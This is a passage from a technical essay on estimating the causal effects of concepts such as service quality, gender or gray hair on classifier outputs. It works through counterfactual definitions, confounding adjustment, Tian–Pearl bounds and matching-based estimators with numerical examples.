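| Bad | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The service was in fact good, and the diner wrote a long review, which got five stars. If we fix every exogenous variable, including the one that made the review long, bad service lowers the rating from 5 to 3, an effect of −2. Conditioning on the text gives the same answer here, since the text shows that the review is long. But if we fix only the diner and the dinner, the effect is 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. For a brief review of the same dinner, it would be 2.5 − 4 = −1.5.

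With only U fixed, the effect can be nonzero even when the intervention sets the service to good and it was already good. The effect is 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 stars for the long review and +0.5 for the brief one, because the formula compares an expectation with a single realized output. Under the other two definitions, both effects are zero.

These discrepancies cancel in the average concept effect, but they distort an explanation given to one person. They also inflate the mean absolute effect, which in this example is half a star even when nothing changes. Subtracting the expected output under good service, 4.5, instead of the actual 5 would remove the problem and give an effect of −2 for both reviews, but that effect would describe the diner's dinner rather than the particular review that the model rated.

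In practice, Abraham and colleagues compute effects from pairs of actual texts, so an unchanged review has an effect of exactly zero. Editors who start from the original also tend to keep some of its length and style, so the measurements hold more fixed than the definition does. Still, the edited texts differed in the 176 pairs they collected of edits made to the same review with the same goal. In most of these pairs, the two texts' majority ratings differed by at most one star. That is reassuring about the benchmark as a whole, but changing the service from bad to good also shifts people's ratings by only about one star on average.

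### Abduction, action and prediction

Toker and colleagues can hold the entire background fixed because they wrote the process that generates their data. They follow Judea Pearl's three-step procedure. First, they work out the values of the exogenous variables in the actual case (abduction). Then they set the concept to its new value (action). Finally, they recompute everything downstream of the concept, using the background values from the first step (prediction).

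The hiring example needs two equations for this, one for education and one for experience:

E = 2 + G + ε_E

W = 1 + 2E + ε_W

The noise terms average zero over all applicants. The abduction step finds their values for this applicant, a woman with three years of education and nine years of experience. Her education gives 3 = 2 + 0 + ε_E, so her ε_E is 1. Her experience gives 9 = 1 + 6 + ε_W, so her ε_W is 2. The action step sets G to 1. In the prediction step, her education becomes 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 years and her experience becomes 1 + 8 + 2 = 11 years, which produces the score of 73 in the earlier table.

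An analyst who skipped the abduction and left the noise at its average would get a man with three years of education and seven years of experience. His score would be 42 + 15 + 7 = 64, the same as the applicant's, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that being a man would have made no difference to her score. She has more education and experience than is usual for a woman, but the analyst has compared her with an average man.

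In a linear model like this one, there is a shortcut, because the total effect is nine points for everybody and we can read it off the coefficients. When the equations contain thresholds, the background decides who is affected at all. A published pair from the simulated interviews with nurses illustrates this. James is a 43-year-old African American man who works in a psychiatric department. His female counterpart works in intensive care. The simulation assigns departments by the equation

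D = round(0.5G + 0.4R + 0.4 + ε_D)

with the result kept between 0 and 3. R is 0 for African American nurses, and the values of D include 1 for intensive care and 2 for psychiatry. For James, 0.9 + ε_D must round to 2, so his noise lies between 0.6 and 1.6. With G set to 0, the sum is 0.4 + ε_D. This rounds to 1 if the noise is below 1.1, and to 2 if it is above. James's noise must have been below 1.1, since the counterfactual nurse moved to intensive care.

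Somebody who had only the original interview and the equations couldn't know that. They could infer that intensive care is more likely, because large noise values are rarer than small ones, and average the model's output over the two departments. The definition of Gat and colleagues uses this average. Toker and colleagues recorded the noise when they generated James, so they do the abduction by looking it up. They also make the output of the language model that writes the interviews deterministic, so that it doesn't add unrecorded noise.

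Even this doesn't keep the rest of the text the same. In the two interviews, the questions about race and about years of nursing swap places, and the nurse gives a different reason for holding a practical nurse's license. Under the definition that fixes every exogenous variable, such rewording counts as part of the effect of gender, because only gender was changed. A nurse who asked how her gender affected the model's prediction would probably not want it included. Averaging over several wordings would reduce its influence, which is a reason to prefer a definition that lets the wording vary, provided that the actual output is averaged in the same way.

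### Whether effects through mediators should count

Suppose the applicant with 64 points complains that the screening model discriminates against women. The developer replies that seven of the nine points come from education and experience, which the employer is entitled to consider.

There is a good case for counting only the two direct points, because the model gives a year of education the same weight for everybody and did not create the difference in schooling. A model with no gender term would still show a total effect of seven points, and removing it would require ignoring education and experience or correcting for gender. Goyal and colleagues describe this kind of comparison for a classifier that recognizes doctors in pictures. Their ideal test replaces the male doctors with female ones dressed and positioned in the same way. Gat and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that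 wrongly ranks an irrelevant concept such as gender above a genuine one such as experience. Direct effects are also better for checking this ranking, because the total effect of gender already includes part of the effect of experience.

The applicant can answer that her education depends on what she is complaining about. She reached three years of education with an ε_E of 1, while the average man reaches it with an ε_E of 0. If ε_E represents ability or persistence, men with her education have, on average, less of it than she does. A model that treats their CVs alike gives them credit for an advantage they got for being men. She could add that the direct effect does not show whether a model relies on education more than the job warrants. If the model gave ten points per year instead of five, the direct effect would still be two points, but the total effect would rise from nine to fourteen.

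The developer can reply to this last point that whether ten points is too many depends on how well education predicts job performance, which one can study without asking about gender. The point about ability is harder to dismiss, but it depends on an interpretation of the noise term that we cannot confirm from a CV.

A compromise is to accept effects through qualifications the job requires and to count effects through any other mediator as discrimination. A nursing license would be an acceptable mediator, but a gap in employment after the birth of a child might not be. This requires a separate effect for each path, and the two sides may then disagree about how to classify each mediator. A causal model can't resolve that disagreement, because the two sides could accept every number in the example and still disagree about what the employer owes the applicant.

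The choice is easier when the purpose is narrower. Testing the accusation that the model penalizes applicants for being women, rather than for having less education, requires the direct effect. A company that wants to know how gender will affect who gets interviews if it adopts the model needs the total effect, whoever is to blame for it. An auditor who reports only the two points should say that education and experience were held fixed, because that is the assumption the applicant is most likely to dispute.

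## Checking what the observed data can determine

Even after an auditor has chosen an effect and decided what stays fixed, the available data may not be enough to determine that effect. An effect is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, one could compute it exactly from unlimited data of the same kind. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference* that causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. Individual effects need much stronger assumptions than average effects do.

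### Comparing like with like

Consider a model that scores restaurant reviews from 0 to 1, and whose average output depends on the dinner as follows:

output = 0.2 + 0.5·food + 0.2·service

Each concept is 1 if good and 0 if bad. The food is good at half the dinners. Because good managers hire both good cooks and good waiters, the service is good at 80% of the dinners with good food but at only 20% of those with bad food.

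| Food | Service | Share of dinners | Model's average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 40% | 0.9 |
| good | bad | 10% | 0.7 |
| bad | good | 10% | 0.4 |
| bad | bad | 40% | 0.2 |

The simplest estimate of the effect of service is the difference between two conditional means, also known as CONEXP, for conditional expectation:

E[f(X) | service=1] − E[f(X) | service=0]

Reviews of well-served dinners average 0.8, since four-fifths of those dinners also had good food. Reviews of badly served dinners average 0.3. The difference is 0.5, although service contributes only 0.2 in the equation. The remaining 0.3 comes from the food, which was good 60 percentage points more often when the service was good.

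Back-door adjustment removes this surplus by comparing reviews of dinners with the same food, then averaging over the food in the proportions found among all dinners. For a concept C and a set of adjustment variables Z, the formula is

E[f(X) | do(C=c)] = Σ_z P(Z=z) · E[f(X) | C=c, Z=z]

Half the dinners had good food, so the average output under good service is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. Under bad service it is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. The difference is 0.2, as it should be. Both calculations use the same four averages and differ only in how they weight them.

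In a causal graph, a back-door path is a route from the concept to the output that starts with an arrow pointing into the concept. Here the path is service ← manager → food → review → output. Food lies on this path, so holding food fixed blocks it, even if nobody recorded who managed the restaurant.

However, nothing in the table shows that the analyst should adjust for food. Perhaps slow waiters let the food get cold. In that case food is a mediator, and if there is no confounding, the total effect of service is the full 0.5. The adjustment formula would then give only the direct effect. The same four rows fit both explanations, so the analyst has to choose between them using knowledge of restaurants.

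Gat and colleagues also warn against adjusting for colliders, which are variables that both the concept and the output influence. Suppose a website hides every review that describes bad service and gets a low score from the model, and shows all the others. Suppose also that service has no effect on the score, and half of the reviews score high whether the service was good or bad. All the visible reviews with bad service then have high scores, but only half of those with good service do. An analyst who looks only at visible reviews would conclude that good service lowers the score.

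### Unmeasured confounders and empty cells

Back-door adjustment gives the right answer only if the adjustment variables block every back-door path. If cheerful diners get friendlier service and also write more cheerfully about everything, adjusting for food leaves the path through cheerfulness open. The recorded data can't rule this out, because they don't include diners' cheerfulness.

The method also requires overlap: every value of the concept must occur with every combination of the variables we adjust for. In the example, the 10% of dinners with good food and bad service can be compared with the 40% where both were good. If food and service were always both good or both bad, the two middle rows of the table would be empty. The remaining outputs, 0.9 and 0.2, would fit a model that responds only to food, only to service, or to both in any proportion.

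Overlap gets harder to satisfy as the number of confounders grows. In Abraham and colleagues' benchmark, each of four aspects of a dinner is positive, negative or not mentioned, which makes 81 combinations. The benchmark started with 2,299 original reviews, or about 28 per combination if they were spread evenly, which is unlikely. Analysts often handle combinations with few or no examples by assuming a formula such as the linear one above, but the missing comparisons then come from the formula, which may be wrong.

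Adjusting for the text itself cannot replace the search for confounders, even though the text contains everything the model could have responded to. Goyal and colleagues point out that an image's pixels are causally downstream of its concepts, so one cannot simply condition on them, and the same is true of the words in a review. A classifier gives the same output for every copy of a review, whether the service was good or bad, so the adjusted effect would be zero for every concept and every model. Overlap would usually fail too, because a text that complains about the waiter rarely comes from a dinner with good service.

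### Whether to trust an adjustment

Adjustment works for the colored bars that Goyal and colleagues generated. Although color matched orientation in 90% of the images, an analyst who adjusts for orientation correctly finds that color has no effect. The network answers "vertical" for vertical bars and "horizontal" for horizontal bars, regardless of color, so the difference between colors is zero within each orientation. Adjustment works here because the analyst knows that orientation is the only confounder, and because the 10% of bars with the less common color for their orientation provide overlap.

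TCAV, the explanation method that gave color a score of 1.0 on these images, makes no such adjustment. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru and colleagues give the score as the fraction of test images for which a small step in the concept's direction inside the network raises the output for the chosen class. A score of 1.0 therefore means that the step raises the output for every image, even if only slightly. The correlation between color and orientation could have tilted the direction learned for "green" toward "vertical". The formula also suggests that even a correct direction could score 1.0 when its effect is too small to change any prediction.

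Goyal and colleagues distrust back-door adjustment for natural images because they doubt that an image's confounders can be listed. Gat and colleagues require the researcher to supply a causal graph, and they consider only graphs from which the effect is identifiable. These positions can be reconciled, because Gat and colleagues describe the graph as expressing the researcher's causal beliefs, and their conclusions about a real model hold only if those beliefs are right. They also prove that any data-generating process can be slightly modified so that an explanation method using only observed data fails. The modification adds an unobserved confounder that reverses the order of two concepts' effects without changing the observed data.

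The appropriate amount of doubt therefore depends on the application. Four aspects of a dinner probably cover most of what a short restaurant review is about, but a street photograph also depends on the weather, the city, the camera and many other things. Even for reviews, cuisine and price are obvious concepts to add.

In *MCCE*, Gao and Chen (2024) assume that the model's output is a linear function of all the concepts behind a text. They show that omitting concepts like these from the annotations can bias the estimated effects of the rest. In the dinner example, regressing the output on service alone gives service an effect of 0.5, because the estimate also reflects the effect of food. If food and service were unrelated, leaving out food would not bias the estimate.

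To test this, they hid one or two of the four aspects in Abraham and colleagues' benchmark and compared the estimated effects with those measured on human-edited reviews. For BERT, a regression on the remaining aspects had an average error of 1.10 with one aspect hidden and 1.29 with two. Their method, MCCE, had errors of 0.99 and 1.02. But the experiment doesn't separate bias from confounding and poor fit. The regression's estimate is its predicted output for the changed concepts minus the model's actual output for the original review, and hiding an aspect makes that prediction worse even when it causes no confounding.

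MCCE tries to compensate for the hidden aspects by adding "pseudo-concepts". These are features of the text, taken from a language model's internal representation, from which it removes everything that the recorded concepts can predict linearly. In the dinner example, if the text reveals the food perfectly, the pseudo-concept is r = food − (0.2 + 0.6·service), and the regression becomes

output = 0.3 + 0.5·service + 0.5·r

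This equation fits every average in the table exactly and still gives service a coefficient of 0.5. In any least-squares regression, adding variables uncorrelated with the existing ones leaves the existing coefficients unchanged. The coefficients that Gao and Chen offer as a global explanation would therefore remain biased.

Recalculating r can improve estimates for single reviews. When the service changes from good to bad at a dinner with good food, recalculating r for the new service gives the correct output, 0.7, but leaving r at its old value gives 0.4. The formula in the MCCE paper appears to include this recalculation. The paper tests MCCE on only one dataset and lists this as a limitation.

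### Two processes that no experiment can tell apart

Observed data can determine an average effect, given the right adjustment variables and enough overlap, but even a perfect experiment may not determine individual effects.

Let C be an applicant's gender, coded as 0 or 1, and let Y be a screening model's decision, with 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection. Let U be an unrecorded part of the applicant's background that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, regardless of gender. In process A, Y = U. In process B, Y = C xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of C and U is 1. Each equation covers the whole process, from the applicant to the text to the decision.

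| Gender C | Background U | Decision in process A | Decision in process B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under both processes, half the applicants are invited if everybody's gender is set to 0, and half if it is set to 1. The average effect of gender is therefore zero in both, and no randomized experiment, however large, could distinguish them. But the mean absolute individual effect is 0 in process A, where gender changes nobody's decision, and 1 in process B, where changing any applicant's gender would reverse the decision.

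Having the screening model isn't enough, because the auditor would still lack the text that the same applicant, with the same U, would have written if they were the other gender.

The ambiguity in this example is typical. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level of Pearl's hierarchy leave some questions at the higher levels undetermined. One exception is a model that would invite everybody when C is 1 and nobody when C is 0, because the two averages then show that every individual effect is 1. Any departure from these extremes, however small, leaves some uncertainty about the individual effects.

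According to the note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, answering counterfactual questions requires the structural equations or some of their properties. A single property can be enough for a useful answer, and even when none is known, the data usually rule out some answers.

### Bounds on the share of people affected

The regulator mentioned earlier wanted to know how many of the rejected applicants over fifty the model would have accepted if they had had a university degree. Suppose an experiment shows that the model would accept 70% of the applicants over fifty if all of them had a degree, and 40% if none did. Each applicant belongs to one of four types, depending on the model's decision with a degree and its decision without one. Those accepted either way and those accepted only with a degree together make up 70% of the applicants, while those accepted either way and those accepted only without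 a degree together make up 40%.

Let a be the share of applicants the model accepts with or without the degree. Then it accepts 0.7 − a only with the degree, accepts 0.4 − a only without it, and rejects the remaining a − 0.1 either way. No share can be negative, so a lies between 0.1 and 0.4.

| Type of applicant | Share if a = 0.4 | Share if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted either way | 0.4 | 0.1 |
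| Accepted only with a degree | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Accepted only without a degree | 0 | 0.3 |
| Rejected either way | 0.3 | 0 |

A degree would therefore turn a rejection into an acceptance for between 30% and 60% of applicants. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula for a concept and an output that each have two values. The share of cases that the concept changes from 0 to 1 lies between

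max(0, p₁ − p₀) and min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of Y=1 when C is set to 1 and to 0. These bounds are sharp, which means that no method can narrow them without further data or assumptions. For processes A and B, they are 0 and 0.5, and each process sits at one end. In the degree example, the total share of applicants affected in either direction could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, so an experiment does not determine the mean absolute effect either.

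The regulator asks only about rejected applicants without a degree. Tian and Pearl call the answer the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that Y would have been 1 had C been 1, given that both were in fact 0. If having a degree is unrelated to how an applicant would fare with or without one, we can bound this probability by dividing both earlier bounds by 0.6, the rejection rate without a degree, so between half and all of these applicants would have been accepted with a degree.

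The remaining uncertainty disappears under monotonicity, the assumption that changing the concept from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Here, it means that no applicant who would be accepted without a degree would be rejected with one. The lower bounds are then the exact values, so the degree changes the decision for 30% of all applicants and for half of the rejected applicants without one. But the assumption fails if the model has learned to reject some applicants who seem overqualified, as it may have. Tian and Pearl provide a partial check. Under monotonicity, the model's actual acceptance rate must lie between the two experimental rates, so a rate of 35% or 75% among applicants from the same population would refute the assumption, while a rate of 55% would be consistent with it but wouldn't confirm it.

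Observed decisions can also narrow the bounds when there is confounding. Suppose half of the observed applicants have degrees, and the model accepts 90% of them but only 10% of the others. Accepted applicants with degrees then make up 45% of all applicants. If everybody had a degree, 70% of all applicants would be accepted, so the other 25 points must come from applicants who actually lack one. Half of the applicants without degrees would therefore be accepted if they had one, and 10% are accepted already. This means that between 44% and 56% of the rejected applicants without degrees would have been accepted with one, a much narrower range than the experiment gives by itself.

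Even wide bounds can settle a dispute. Tian and Pearl discuss courts that assign responsibility for a disease when exposure more than doubles its risk. They show that, without confounding, this increase is enough to conclude that the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the disease. In hiring, if a model would reject 60% of applicants as women and 20% as men, at least two-thirds of the women it rejects would have been accepted as men. This bound can show that most complaints are justified, though not which ones. It assumes that the women and men who apply don't differ in other ways that affect how the model would treat them.

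Recording more about each case can also narrow the bounds without additional assumptions. Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, computes the bounds separately within groups that share recorded characteristics and then combines them. If an auditor had recorded U, an experiment within each group would distinguish processes A and B completely. Most concepts and ratings have more than two values, and Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove sharp bounds for any number of values of either. The bounds apply to questions such as whether good service would have raised a review from three stars to five.

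### Models that permit counterfactual questions

Another approach is to build the model so that observed data can answer the question. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, ask which classes of models allow this. They call a class causally interpretable for a question if any two models in it that agree on all the observed data (the concepts, the image and the prediction) also give the same counterfactual answer.

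They prove that black-box models, which predict directly from the image, are never causally interpretable in this sense. In their example, a model rates faces as attractive or not, and the question is how it would have rated a smiling person if that person had not smiled. One black box responds to the smile, and another responds to the background cause of the smile, which always coincides with it in the data. Both make the same predictions on this data, but only the first would have changed its prediction if the person had not smiled.

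For instance, if every smiling person in the photographs is at a party and no unsmiling person is, the second model may have learned to recognize party decorations. Somebody with access to the model could tell which of the two it is by giving it a picture of an unsmiling guest at a party, but they would have to make that picture because the data contain none.

Concept-based models predict from recorded concepts instead of pixels, so the party decorations are not an input. But such a model is causally interpretable for a change in a concept only if it uses no other concept that the changed one influences. Smiling raises the cheekbones, so a model that uses both smiling and cheekbones is not causally interpretable for a change in smiling.

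Hwang and colleagues describe a model that predicts "attractive" if a person smiles or has high cheekbones. For a smiling man with high cheekbones, the prediction without the smile depends on whether his cheekbones would still look high. They give two processes that produce the same data but different probabilities that his cheekbones would still look high. In one, how cheekbones look with a smile and how they look without one depend on separate chance factors, and the probability is 0.3. (They print 0.2, but their stated parameters give 0.3.) In the other, the two outcomes share a chance factor, and the probability is 0.5.

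If the model uses only smiling and gender, this problem does not arise. We can recognize the two concepts in the photograph, replace "smiling" with "not smiling", and look up the model's prediction for that combination. Building such a model requires knowing only what smiling influences, not the whole causal graph.

Choosing a model whose response can be estimated correctly can mean accepting lower accuracy. Hwang and colleagues trained four models on 60,000 generated images of colored digits, some with a bar at the top, where the digit influenced whether there was a bar. The model that used the digit, the color and the bar was the most accurate, but its estimated response to a changed digit was badly wrong. The models that ignored the bar gave correct estimates. All four models gave correct estimates for a change of color, which influences neither the digit nor the bar.

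They also tried the method on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The model that used only smiling and gender consistently predicted higher attractiveness with a smile, while models that also used the cheekbones often did not. They consider the first result closer to common sense. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows the true counterfactual predictions, and a model can depart from common sense.

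In Toker and colleagues' hiring simulation, gender influences education, which influences work experience. Under the restriction, the total effect of gender can be determined only for a screening model that uses neither education nor experience. Such a model could use gender itself, but few employers would want it, and many could not legally use it. The restriction does not apply to the direct effect of gender. Education and experience keep their actual values when gender is changed, so there is no need to estimate what they would have been. The direct effect can be estimated for a concept-based model that uses all three, provided that the data contain enough comparable applicants of the other gender.

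Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, also design models that answer counterfactual questions, but the questions are about the model's own reasoning. In their example, a model infers smoking from lung cancer and then heart attacks from smoking. Changing "lung cancer" inside the model changes its value for "smoking", even though in the world smoking causes lung cancer. Hwang and colleagues object that methods of this kind often don't guarantee consistent counterfactual answers. This objection matters more for questions about the world, such as how the model would have rated the same patient without lung cancer, than for questions about the model's internal steps, which can all be inspected.

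### The probability of sufficiency as an explanation

Bjøru and colleagues show what adding assumptions makes it possible to calculate for an ordinary black box. They explain two image classifiers trained on CelebA, one of which predicts whether a person is young. They supply a causal graph of the concepts and a trained image generator that redraws a photograph with different concepts. They measure the probability of sufficiency, which here is the probability that changing a concept would have changed the classifier's prediction.

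Giving gray hair to people who didn't have it and whom the classifier considered young changed the prediction to "old" in 31.8% of cases. Adding glasses did so in 0.2%, and removing makeup in none. The effect of gray hair was much stronger for men (58.0%) than for women (18.1%), which a developer might want to investigate. But Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that the generator drew gray hair comparatively poorly, which may account for some of the changed predictions.

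Changing age itself is harder, because aging can also lead to gray hair or glasses. When the generator made one young woman in a photograph look older without adding either, the classifier still predicted "young". It predicted "old" if she also had gray hair, glasses or both. The probability of sufficiency therefore depends on how likely this woman would be to have gray hair or glasses if she were old. Bjøru and colleagues calculated it in several ways.

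| What the calculation assumes about the concepts | Probability that the prediction changes to "old" |
|---|---|
| Fully specified structural equations | 0.121 |
| The causal graph, with any equations that fit the data | between 0.121 and 0.138 |
| No influence of age on hair or glasses | 0 |

Only the fully specified model gives an exact answer, and Bjøru and colleagues stress that no amount of observational or experimental data can reveal the true equations. The interval in the second row reflects the same uncertainty as the bounds for the applicants. The data show how common gray hair is among the young and the old, but not whether the few young people who have it would also have had it if they had been old. The interval is probably narrow because gray hair and glasses are rare among young women. When Bjøru and colleagues instead drew new values for hair and glasses, ignoring what the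 photograph shows, they got 0.137, near the other end of the interval.

These intervals cover only uncertainty about the equations. They take the graph and the generator as given, though both are debatable. The researchers built the graph partly from correlations and used a language model to choose the direction of the arrows. They also made age and gender independent, although the two are related in the data. The generator treats age as either young or old, so it may make a person near the boundary look younger even when the intervention concerns something else. Hwang and colleagues' impossibility result still applies to the classifier. The intervals can be narrow because these assumptions add information that is missing from the observed data.

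Bjøru and colleagues also compared their measure with TCAV on the classifier for attractiveness. For men it classified as unattractive, TCAV gave arched eyebrows a score of 0.977, the highest of any change they examined in men. But giving arched eyebrows to the young men in this group changed the prediction in only 0.3% of cases. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts may have influenced TCAV.

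The two numbers need not conflict, because many small increases can produce a high TCAV score without pushing any prediction over the threshold. The reverse change is harder to explain this way. Removing arched eyebrows from young men who had them changed the prediction to "attractive" in 21.4% of cases, while the TCAV score for the removal was only 0.011 for men of all ages. TCAV's direction for eyebrows may include features other than eyebrows, or the generator may alter more than the eyebrows when it removes them.

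## Estimating effects from examples already observed

Researchers who want to explain a text classifier often have only restaurant reviews, the classifier's output for each one, and labels for the concepts that influenced them. Even when these data are enough to determine average effects, they don't include the review a particular diner would have written after a different dinner. Every method therefore has to use a substitute, such as a regression's prediction, another diner's review or a second model's output.

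### Regressing the output on the concepts

The least demanding method is the S-Learner, which Abraham and colleagues adapted from research on treatment effects. The S stands for "single", because a single regression covers every value of the treatment. This regression predicts the classifier's output from the labels for food, service, ambiance and noise. To estimate how better service would change the output for a review, the analyst enters the review's labels into the regression twice, once as they are and once with service changed to good, and subtracts the first prediction from the second.

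With a plain linear regression, the answer is the same for everyone. In the earlier dinner example, good service adds 0.2 whatever the food was like. Abraham and colleagues use a logistic regression instead, in which each concept adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), of a probability p. Suppose p is the probability that a review is positive, and the fitted regression is

log-odds = −1 + 3·food + 1·service

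If the food was bad, better service raises p by 23 percentage points, from 0.27 to 0.50. If the food was good, it raises p by only 7 points, from 0.88 to 0.95. This difference comes entirely from the shape of the logistic curve, which flattens near 0 and 1. If a classifier treated praise of the waiter as sarcasm whenever the food was bad, the regression would miss this unless the analyst added a term for the combination of food and service.

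Even with such a term, two reviews with the same labels get the same estimate. Each of the other three aspects has three possible values, so a change from bad to good service can have at most 27 different estimated effects. The S-Learner's estimand is therefore the average effect among dinners with the same labels, and averaging its estimates over all reviews gives the average concept effect. It can't estimate the individual effect, because a terse reviewer and a gushing one get the same estimate if their labels match. When nothing changes, the estimated effect is exactly zero, since both predictions come from the same regression.

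### Borrowing another diner's review

Matching uses a real review in place of the missing counterfactual one. In the version that Abraham and colleagues call Approx, the analyst picks a random review that has the target value of the concept and the same labels as the original for everything else. The estimated effect is the classifier's output for that review minus its output for the original.

The classifier gives the lobster review from earlier 4.0 stars, and the true effect of friendly service is +1.0. The analyst doesn't know that effect but has five candidates with good service, none of which mentions noise. The first candidate is an example from Gat and colleagues. The other texts and all the numbers are invented.

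| Candidate | Food | Ambiance | Similarity to the original | Classifier's rating | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." | good | good | 0.62 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| 2. "Superb scallops, lovely room, charming waiter." | good | good | 0.71 | 4.9 | +0.9 |
| 3. "Decent pasta, pleasant enough room, polite staff." | good | good | 0.48 | 4.1 | +0.1 |
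| 4. "Excellent lobster and friendly waiter." | good | not mentioned | 0.85 | 4.6 | +0.6 |
| 5. "Terrible lobster, dated decor, but friendly waiter." | bad | bad | 0.80 | 2.1 | −1.9 |

Only candidates 1 to 3 have the right labels. Approx picks one of them at random, so its estimate is 0.8, 0.9 or 0.1, with an average of 0.6. The average is below the true effect partly because of candidate 3, whose author is lukewarm about everything. Candidate 3 still has the right labels because "decent" and "excellent" food both count as good.

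A match shares the measured concepts with the original review but not the writer's background. With enough matches, their average rating approaches the classifier's average for well-served reviews with these labels, here 4.6. Subtracting this diner's own rating gives our estimate of 0.6. Suppose badly served reviews with the same labels get 3.8 stars on average. The average effect among such dinners is then 4.6 − 3.8 = 0.8, and our estimate of 0.6 equals neither this average effect nor the effect for this diner. Averaging the estimates for all badly served reviews with these labels does give 0.8. Matching therefore estimates an effect averaged over similar cases, and its result for one review is best treated as a noisy estimate of that average.

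### Deciding which reviews are similar

When there are too many confounders for exact matching, medical researchers often match on the propensity score, the probability that a unit gets the treatment given its confounders. If two dinners were equally likely to have good service, but only one did, comparing them is fair on average, even if they differ in other ways.

Gat and colleagues tested a version in which a classifier estimates this probability from the text of the review. It did no better than choosing candidates at random, probably because the text already reveals whether the service was good. A review that complains about a rude waiter gets a probability of good service near 0, while all the candidates get one near 1, so the closest candidate is the one whose praise of the service is hardest to recognize. A score based on food, ambiance and noise would avoid this.

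Another option is to compare the texts themselves. An encoder converts each text into a vector, called an embedding, and the analyst picks the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to the original, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the table, the nearest candidate is number 4, which doesn't mention the decor. The next is number 5, and using it as the match would suggest that friendly service lowers the restaurant's rating by almost two stars. A general-purpose encoder can easily make this mistake, because reviews of terrible lobster and excellent lobster share the same topic.

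Training the encoder to predict star ratings causes a different problem because it draws together reviews with the same rating. If a review's match has the same rating as the original, service will appear to have no effect. When Gat and colleagues tried such an encoder, its estimates gave the wrong direction of effect more often than those of an encoder without this training.

### Training an encoder to find matches

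Gat and colleagues therefore trained an encoder specifically for matching. For each training review and each concept change, they assembled four sets of texts. For the lobster review and a change to good service, the sets could include the following.

| Set | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | ChatGPT changes the service and keeps the other concepts | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." |
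| Valid matches | Other reviews with the same food, ambiance and noise | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." |
| Misspecified counterfactuals | ChatGPT changes a concept other than service | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." |
| Misspecified matches | Other reviews that differ in food, ambiance or noise | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." |

The encoder should rank these sets by similarity to the original in the order the table lists them. Counterfactuals come first because they share the writer's style as well as the other concepts. The hardest part is ranking the valid match above the misspecified counterfactual. The valid match, a review of the pizza, shares almost no words with the original, while the misspecified counterfactual, an edited review, shares nearly all of them, so an encoder that relied on wording would reverse the two.

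Four sets make six pairs, and each pair contributes one term to the training loss. If s₊ is the original's similarity to a text from the set that should rank higher, and s₋ its similarity to a text from the other set, the term is

loss = −ln [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ)) ]

The constant τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss, and Gat and colleagues set it to 0.1. In the table of candidates, number 2 is a valid match with a similarity of 0.71, and number 5 is a misspecified match with a similarity of 0.80. These similarities give a fraction of 0.29 and a loss of 1.24. If training raised the valid match's similarity to 0.80 and lowered the misspecified match's to 0.50, the loss would fall to 0.05.

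Once the encoder was trained, explaining 100 reviews by matching took 0.27 seconds, compared with about 245 seconds when ChatGPT rewrote each review. The matches can be reused with any classifier, so a company can compare several screening models on the same pairs of texts.

The encoder may not need all four sets. Gat and colleagues retrained it without each of them and measured how far the estimated changes in the classifiers' output probabilities were from the changes measured on human edits. When the candidates were real reviews, this error was between 0.65 and 0.67 for every version, including one trained without any text from ChatGPT. The versions differed clearly only when the candidates included edited texts. With misspecified counterfactuals among the candidates, the full method had an error of 0.70, and a version trained without misspecified counterfactuals had an error of 0.83.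 If the candidates are all real reviews, concept labels alone are probably enough to train the encoder.

### Averaging over several matches

One can average the estimates from the K nearest matches instead of using only the nearest. Gat and colleagues found that ten matches worked better than one for every method they tried. To explain this, they define an approximated counterfactual as a text for which the classifier's output equals its output for the true counterfactual plus an error that is zero on average. If the errors of different matches are independent, averaging K of them divides the variance by K.

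The results for random candidates support this explanation. Ten random candidates are no more similar to the original than one, so averaging them can help only by canceling noise. Averaging reduced the error from 0.66 to 0.54, averaged over five classifiers and three ways of measuring the error. For the trained encoder, the error fell from 0.52 to 0.46. If independent noise were the only problem, using ten matches would have cut the typical error by about two-thirds. Much of the error must therefore have another source. The definition assumes that errors average to zero, but the errors from using real reviews with the wrong food or a different kind of writer need not do so.

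A large K makes this worse, because each additional match is less similar than the one before. Averaging all five candidates for the lobster review gives 4.1 stars and an effect of only +0.1, since the match with terrible lobster now counts as much as the one with scallops. When K covers every review with good service, we subtract the original's rating from their average rating. Averaged over all the reviews with bad service, this is the unadjusted difference between conditional means, which retains all the confounding.

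For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the trained encoder's error fell as K increased to about 20, then rose. At around K=100, it was as high as with a single match. Gat and colleagues say they chose K=10 arbitrarily and suggest tuning K for each review in future work. Tuning it this way seems right because the number of good candidates varies. The lobster review has three, but a review with a rarer combination of concepts may have none.

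### Training a second model to imitate the first

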